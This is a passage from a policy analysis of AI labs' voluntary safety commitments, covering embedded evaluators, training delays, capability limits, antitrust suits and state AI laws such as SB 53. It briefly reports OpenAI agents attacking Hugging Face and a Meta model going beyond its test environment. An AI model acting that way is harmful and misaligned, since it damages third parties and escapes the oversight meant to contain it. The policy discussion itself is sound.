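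Three of these companies had already accepted a different kind of outside scrutiny. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that they agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess early versions of their models before release. The agreement dates from May, so Amodei's essay can't have caused it. It also covers the models rather than what happens inside the companies, so government testers who receive a model shortly before its release may never learn that an earlier version misbehaved during training.

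Google DeepMind and Meta may be unwilling to admit evaluators, or they may be waiting for more than two companies to do it first. As with Granovetter's crowds, an observer can't tell which from their inaction.

### Other reasons OpenAI might have had

OpenAI might have admitted assessors even if Amodei had never published his essay, because it had a reputation to repair after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack also strengthened the case for this particular measure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sound if the dangerous behaviour can begin before the final tests.

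The timing suggests that Amodei still made a difference. The attack was public by early August, and that month OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Altman did not promise evaluators employee-like access until September, hours after Amodei had done so in almost the same words. The attack helps to explain why OpenAI wanted to act, but the essay better explains why Altman chose this measure and announced it that day.

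Pressure from staff may have contributed too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had signed the employees' statement in July, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning in the same week that Amodei published his essay. But the employees' statement didn't mention embedded evaluators, and senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed it, though their companies hadn't admitted any. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it too, so the statement and the essay came partly from the same people and shouldn't be counted as independent influences.

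The companies also had reason to expect more government involvement. In early August they met officials at the White House and came away with a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, according to Nolan (2026). By September there was, in Berkowitz's words, "a sudden surge of public and congressional outrage". On 30 September, the day after the companies signed the accord, METR's president gave the Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack. A company that expected a strict law might have admitted evaluators to make the law seem unnecessary.

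OpenAI was under additional pressure to show that outsiders were checking its work. According to Not For Private Gain, state attorneys general had obtained commitments from the company about the kinds of safety decisions that preceded the attack.

Expected regulation can't fully explain what OpenAI did, since Google and Meta faced the same Congress and haven't done the same. A recent incident can't fully explain it either, because Meta had also disclosed that one of its models went beyond its test environment. The two companies that acted were Anthropic, which had made the promise first, and OpenAI, which had the most damaging incident. With so few companies, nobody can separate the effects of Amodei's example from those of OpenAI's own troubles. If Google DeepMind now admitted evaluators on terms like Anthropic's without having had a serious incident, that would be stronger evidence of a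 spreading norm.

### Anthropic delays a model

Slowing down is a bigger sacrifice for a company than giving evaluators access, and so far no company has clearly followed another in doing it. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make AI more capable.

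Anthropic argued in February against slowing down alone, but it has since slowed down slightly on its own. In the simple game with two developers, each must either pace or race, so a slight slowdown isn't an option. Real companies can slow down by a few weeks to see whether others follow, which limits their losses if nobody does.

Anthropic's six-week delay probably won't give the world much more time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect could be this small because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it won't lose the full six weeks, and its rivals aren't losing any time.

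A leading company that slows down alone can postpone the first dangerous system by no more than its lead over the next company. Suppose Anthropic would have built such a system on day 300 and its closest rival on day 303. If Anthropic alone waits 42 days, the first dangerous system is delayed by only 3 days, because the rival still builds one on day 303, whereas if both companies wait, it is delayed by the full 42.

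The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix problems in its own model, or if a rival responds. Six weeks of delay also costs Anthropic more than another essay would, so it is a stronger signal of the company's intentions. No rival seems to have announced a matching delay, but it has been less than a week.

### OpenAI proposes a limit

Also on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, in The Next Web, reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

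They suggested measuring AI's ability by its perplexity, an idea from Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. If a model always gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean. Companies might agree not to go below a certain perplexity on a hidden set of texts until they had met the conditions.

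Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, a company could stay within the limit and still race to build more capable models, because a model can get much better at hacking or programming through trial and error without getting better at predicting text.

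Even with these objections, the exchange suggests that disclosure spreads more easily than restraint. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had released data on the perplexity of its models by 28 November. Anthropic released its own within a week of that date. Publishing the data didn't require either company to slow down. The data could later help with verification, but only if the companies agree on what to measure.

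Pachocki and Kaplan both signed the employees' July statement requesting tools to pace AI, and less than five months later they were publicly discussing one such tool. John Schulman had hoped for something close to this when he signed. It probably helped that Pachocki and Kaplan each knew the other had accepted the need for this work, though they might have done it without the statement.

### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

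Companies that try to coordinate face a legal risk that most norm followers don't. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

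US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, but generally allows each of them to reach the same decision independently. An AI company's promise to slow down if its rivals do would reassure them without making the company fall behind if they don't. However, the promise also looks like an offer, and a rival's public acceptance could look like an agreement. An unconditional delay like Anthropic's is probably safer legally, but it does less to persuade other companies to slow down.

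Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The suit hasn't stopped executives from talking, since Altman and Brockman proposed their limits more than two months after it began. But it could still stop company lawyers from approving a joint commitment, and outsiders probably wouldn't hear about one they blocked.

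### A promise not to destroy satellites

Governments don't have this legal problem, and a recent American promise shows how a commitment can spread among them. In November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and invited other countries to make the same promise.

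Canada made the promise in May. New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland and France followed before the end of the year. The European Union's members joined as a group in August 2023, and by the end of that year 37 countries had made the promise.

In December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling on all states to commit not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Those three and the United States, which had already made the commitment, are the only countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles. The commitment had therefore spread quickly, but only to countries that had never destroyed a satellite this way.

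The vote also shows how much an endorsement can overstate commitment. About four fifths of UN members (155) voted for the resolution, but by the end of 2023 about a fifth (37) had made the promise themselves. That is well short of the one third at which the norms Finnemore and Sikkink studied began to spread rapidly. At least 118 of the countries that supported the resolution hadn't made the promise, although most of them would have given up nothing by doing so.

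No country is known to have destroyed a satellite in a test in the three years after the American promise. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because such tests were already rare. China, the United States, India and Russia each destroyed a satellite between January 2007 and November 2021, an average of one test every 3.7 years. At that rate, a gap of three years would happen by chance about 45% of the time.

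The United States also had good reasons to keep its promise whatever other countries did. It had shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite, so it had less need to do so again, and debris from tests threatens its satellites, which outnumber any other country's. Other governments can easily check whether it keeps the promise, because radar can track the debris from a test. A country that limits its most advanced AI gives up something more valuable, and other countries would find it much harder to confirm that it had done so.

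### Agreements between states on AI

Amodei's proposals for international agreements partly reflect this difference. He thinks the most feasible agreement would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival states to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that can build improved versions of itself would be the hardest to agree on. ABC News reports that he compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with enough to deter an attack.

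The missile treaties worked partly because satellites could photograph missile silos and inspectors could count warheads. Nobody can count AI progress in the same way, and a fast training run may look much like a slow one from outside. Embedded evaluators could help if the American and Chinese governments both accepted them. But Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish much of its evidence for fear of helping competitors, and the two governments would have more to fear from each other.

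Amodei acknowledges that getting China to cooperate would be difficult. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. His argument is more plausible if China slows down too, and President Trump opposes a slowdown because he expects that China wouldn't.

A future president could still begin with a promise that binds only the United States, like the anti-satellite promise Harris announced in 2022. If the new promise spread the same way, the first countries to copy it would be American allies without a frontier developer of their own. Dozens of them might join within two years, but China could still be building more capable models as fast as before.

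## Have endorsements helped AI laws to pass against opposition?

California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI in 2024 and another in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced both. Each time, prominent scientists supported him, and he said he was writing the companies' own promises into law. So neither the scientists' support nor the companies' promises can explain on their own why only one bill became law.

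### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, compares the bill with its successor. Under SB 1047, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut a model down before training it. They couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance, and a new state board would have overseen the system. The penalty for a first offence could have been up to 10% of what the developer spent on computing to train the model.

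Newsom vetoed the bill at the urging of Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight Democratic members of Congress from California, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). OpenAI also opposed it, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). The members of Congress argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", so a law shouldn't depend on them.

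The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said that California should probably pass it. Anthropic suggested amendments, and Wiener accepted many of them. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic then wrote to Newsom on 21 August 2024 that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden", but the company did not ask him to sign it.

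In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

### What changed in the second bill

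After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report. One of the group's three leaders was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published its report in June 2025 and recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on the group's recommendations.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The table compares it with the vetoed bill and with what companies had already promised.

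| Subject | Earlier voluntary promise | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Adopt set safeguards before training | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Dangerous models | Don't develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds (Seoul, 2024) | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Explain how the company decides |
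| Outside checks | External testing (White House, 2023) | Mandatory audits | Say how far outside evaluators took part |
| Reporting on models | Publish reports on new models (White House, 2023) | Publish redacted compliance records | Publish a report with each new model |
| Maximum penalty | None | 10% of the training computing cost, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in danger. It protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

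Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, allowed penalties of up to $10 million and covered companies with revenue above $100 million. It also protected contractors who reported dangers. According to the committee, Wiener's side dropped these provisions to address opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, still opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet said they would oppose it unless it changed further.

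### Did anyone cite promises as a reason to wait?

In his veto message, Newsom pointed to what governments were already doing about AI. The US AI Safety Institute was writing guidance, California's agencies were studying threats to infrastructure, and he had just signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills. He didn't mention the companies' promises, though a governor might be expected to cite them if pledges replace laws. Zoe Lofgren, who led the opposition in the House, made a similar argument when she praised the veto. Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance", she said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

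This resembles the substitution argument, except that the substitute was future government action rather than a company's pledge. It proved a poor substitute, as Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI four months later and his administration then dropped "safety" from the institute's name.

Opponents of SB 53 didn't rely on the promises either, at least in the letter the committee reprinted at length. In it, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that the bill judged companies by their size, put trade secrets at risk and fined people for paperwork errors, but they didn't argue that voluntary frameworks made the law unnecessary.

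These documents are a limited test of substitution. Lobbyists may say things in private that they leave out of a letter, and a legislator who decides that the companies are already dealing with the problem may never introduce a bill, in which case there would be no veto message to read. The documents do show that substitution wasn't the main public argument against either bill.

### From promise to statute

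The evidence that promises helped to prepare the law is much more direct. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, so reporting had to become mandatory. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish the kind of document that companies had promised at Seoul 16 months earlier.

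Supporters of California's SB 53 pointed to AI companies' voluntary commitments to answer the charge that the bill was a burden. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that the duties were minimal compared with what large companies were "already voluntarily doing", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). A company that has published a framework and told investors about it can't easily claim that having to publish one would be a serious burden. According to Lawfare, the law also binds developers that hadn't followed the best practices voluntarily.

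But Senator Scott Wiener had tried the same argument a year earlier. When SB 1047 passed the Assembly in August 2024, his office said it "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made. Bengio also compared its safety requirements with the White House commitments. The argument was partly true, since companies had promised to test their models and hold back dangerous ones. But they hadn't promised to accept audits under state rules or to pay a share of their training costs if something went wrong. Google and OpenAI fought the bill even though they had made the White House commitments.

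SB 53 wrote the promises to disclose information into law but left out the Seoul promise to hold back models that are too dangerous. SB 1047 would have made that promise a legal duty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it identifies in a model already in use.

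That criticism is right about the law's own standards, but the law also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If a framework promises to withhold a dangerous model, releasing that model would break the law. The developer can avoid this by rewriting the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law mainly makes it harder to abandon a promise secretly. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, and explained why in public.

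The maximum fine for one violation is also small. It is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company to which the stricter duties apply. On the sceptics' condition, a developer that would gain $20 million from skipping a promised test would skip it even if it were certain to pay that fine. The law may still improve compliance by making violations easier to prove and more embarrassing, and by protecting the employees most likely to know about them.

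### What Anthropic's endorsement can explain

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill, and calls this a big win for Wiener. In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic argued that without a law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Five months later, the company cited competition as one reason for dropping its own promise to pause.

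The votes show no sign that the endorsement decided the outcome. The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May, and the Assembly's privacy committee had approved the bill by 10 to 0 over the summer. The Assembly then passed the final version by 45 to 7, four days after Anthropic endorsed it. A year earlier, the Assembly had passed SB 1047 by 49 to 15, although Google and OpenAI opposed that bill and Anthropic's support for it was lukewarm. SB 53 got fewer votes against, but also four fewer in favour, because more of the Assembly's 80 members didn't vote.

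Even the fall in opposition may have been due to the amendments that weakened the bill, which appeared on 5 September, three days before Anthropic announced its endorsement. Some legislators who would have voted against audits and $10 million fines may have been willing to let a milder bill pass. Anthropic may have endorsed the bill for the same reason, since it praised the bill in its letter for avoiding the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

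Getting Newsom's signature was always the bigger obstacle. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) credited the experts' report he had commissioned and stressed that there were no national AI safety standards. He didn't mention Anthropic or any other company. A company could still have influenced him, since a governor would hardly say so in writing. But the bill followed much of the report, and that would probably have been enough for him to sign it, even though SB 53 still singled out the largest models, which had been his main complaint about SB 1047.

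Companies' influence on a bill's text is easier to see than their influence on votes. Anthropic's suggestions changed SB 1047, and industry groups' objections changed SB 53. A developer can offer its support in return for a narrower bill, in which case the endorsement is partly a result of the amendments. Supporters of a strict law therefore have reason to check what legislators cut from a bill before a developer endorsed it.

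### New York and Illinois

Legislators elsewhere imitated even the vetoed bill. On the day of the veto, Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that advises legislators, predicted that other states would copy the bill or do something similar, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, but gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

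Hinton and Bengio supported the RAISE Act. Its opponents included Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In November 2025 the fund said it would campaign against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the bill and was running for Congress. A year later Brockman and Altman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Legislators had good reason to give the fund's campaign more weight than this proposal, since the campaign targeted a legislator for sponsoring a bill and the proposal wasn't attached to one.

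Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline but lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. It applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. Both figures match SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

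New York adopted much of California's compromise. That made New York's law easier for companies to accept, because they could use one framework in both states, but concessions Wiener had made to Californian opponents also shaped it.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators had removed this requirement from their own bill. The Illinois law is evidence that a modest statute, or the promises behind it, doesn't limit what later legislators will demand.

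The governor of Illinois signed the bill in July 2026, two months before the six companies promised an outside auditor in the White House Accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI gave up less by making that promise than they would have a year earlier, because Illinois was already going to require audits of large frontier developers. Any later claim that the accord made audits normal will need to account for the Illinois law.

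### A voluntary code attached to a law in Europe

The European Union instead combined binding duties with a voluntary code. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra ones for the most capable models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that describes how to fulfil these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it, which the Commission says will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must still fulfil the duties and show compliance in some other way.

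Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which nobody could enforce, but refused to sign the EU code. One refusal doesn't prove much, especially since the code also covers copyright and Meta gave legal reasons. Still, the sceptics would expect this refusal from a company that is more reluctant to make promises when a regulator will read them. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

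California's SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety plans, whereas in Europe they give them privately to a regulator, as Senator Scott Wiener's office points out in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. This makes California's law stricter in one respect, and it matters for norms because rivals and employees can read the plans and respond to them.

### Resistance from the White House

In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. Trump then publicly opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, although the three men led companies he said he wanted to help win. ABC News listed his opposition among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, together with competition and the pursuit of profit.

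Trump's administration had also been trying to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month anyway.

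Altman said in September 2026 that he welcomed a "federal framework" for the safety of advanced AI, and Anthropic and Newsom had also asked for national standards. Supporters of a federal law may want it to extend duties like California's to the whole country, or to cancel them and put little in their place. Newsom's signing message asked for standards that would "maintain or exceed" SB 53's protections, but an executive who asks only for a single national standard hasn't said whether it should be strict.

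The company heads' statements don't seem to have changed any votes in Congress. In early December 2026, the main American laws on frontier developers were still three state laws. The governors of California, New York and Illinois had signed them before Amodei published his essay, so the September endorsements can't have helped them pass.

The only official position that may have changed is Trump's. Seventeen days after the essay, he endorsed the White House Accord. But the accord doesn't require anyone to slow down, and officials had been discussing a voluntary framework with the companies since early August. If the company heads influenced him, they persuaded him to accept some of the safety measures but none of the pacing. The attack on Hugging Face and the anger in Congress could also explain his endorsement.

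### What a national promise did for a costly policy

None of these cases shows what would have happened without the promise or the endorsement. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz could make that comparison because they ran experiments, though on a different promise, the Paris Agreement on climate change. Each member country sets its own target for cutting emissions and, as with the AI commitments, faces no penalty under the agreement for missing it.

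In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) asked 2,230 American adults in late 2018 to imagine the near future. Some read that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its emissions by 25%. Others read that it had refused to join or make any pledge. Everyone then saw policies in pairs and chose one from each pair. A 25% cut would raise the average household's energy bill by $32 a month, a 10% cut would raise it by $10, and doing nothing would leave it unchanged. In a follow-up, 1,248 more people read that the country had pledged to cut emissions by either 10% or 30%.

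| Share preferring | No pledge | Pledged 10% | Pledged 25% | Pledged 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% cut over no action | 64% | 76% | 78% | 69% |
| 25% cut over 10% cut | 36% | 28% | 65% | 57% |
| 10% cut over no action | 74% | 84% | 75% | 71% |

A pledge of 25% raised support for the larger cut from a minority to a clear majority. Support rose across parties, and among Republicans the share preferring a 25% cut to doing nothing went from 46% to 66%. However, the president in the scenario was unnamed, so respondents had no party leader to react against. A pledge associated with Trump or a Democrat might have less effect.

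The 10% pledge is more worrying for anyone who hopes that modest commitments will lead to stronger ones. It made people more willing to do something, but it reduced the share who preferred the larger cut to the smaller one from 36% to 28%. Tingley and Tomz suggest this is because people judge a policy by whether it meets the target their government has announced. The conflicting experiments on companies' pledges showed a similar pattern, so the accord might help a law on audits and hurt one on pacing.

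The questions may have exaggerated the effect. Participants who had read about a pledge also read, next to each policy, whether it would honour or violate that pledge. In a real debate, opponents would talk about the policy's cost instead, and many voters wouldn't know that their government had promised anything.

Somebody usually has to remind them, often through criticism. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), Tingley and Tomz tested the effect of such criticism. In the first of four experiments, 2,884 Americans read that the United States had pledged to cut emissions by 25% and had then done nothing, passed laws to cut them by 5%, or kept its promise in full. Half of them also read that many foreign countries had said the United States should be ashamed.

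Criticism from other countries made almost no difference when the government had done nothing, because only 17% approved of that anyway. It also made little difference when the government had kept its promise, with approval at 73% without criticism and 70% with it. But when the government had cut emissions by only 5%, criticism lowered approval from 64% to 42%. Going from partial to full compliance therefore raised approval by 9 points without criticism, but by about 30 if other countries criticised the government only when it fell short.

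This helps to explain why partial compliance is so attractive when nobody is watching. A government gets most of the credit for a small step, and a company that admits evaluators for six weeks may too. In November, critics told reporters that OpenAI's arrangements fell short of Altman's promise, much as foreign countries criticized the government in the experiment. The experiment suggests that the critics were right to focus on a half-kept promise, but it measured approval of an imaginary government immediately after people read about the criticism. Real criticism reaches fewer people, and approving of a policy is different from voting for a law.

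In a later experiment with 2,878 people, criticism from American allies had about the same effect as criticism from other countries. The effect differed more by respondents' party. In the first experiment, criticism of the 5% cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

Tingley and Tomz also tested two government replies to criticism. Criticism lowered the government's approval by 22 points when it said nothing, 16 when it told other countries to stop meddling, and 8 when it apologised and promised to do more. An apology is easy to make, and the experiment couldn't show how long people would go on accepting one if the government still did nothing. In November, OpenAI made its critics a similar promise to do more, but did not apologise.
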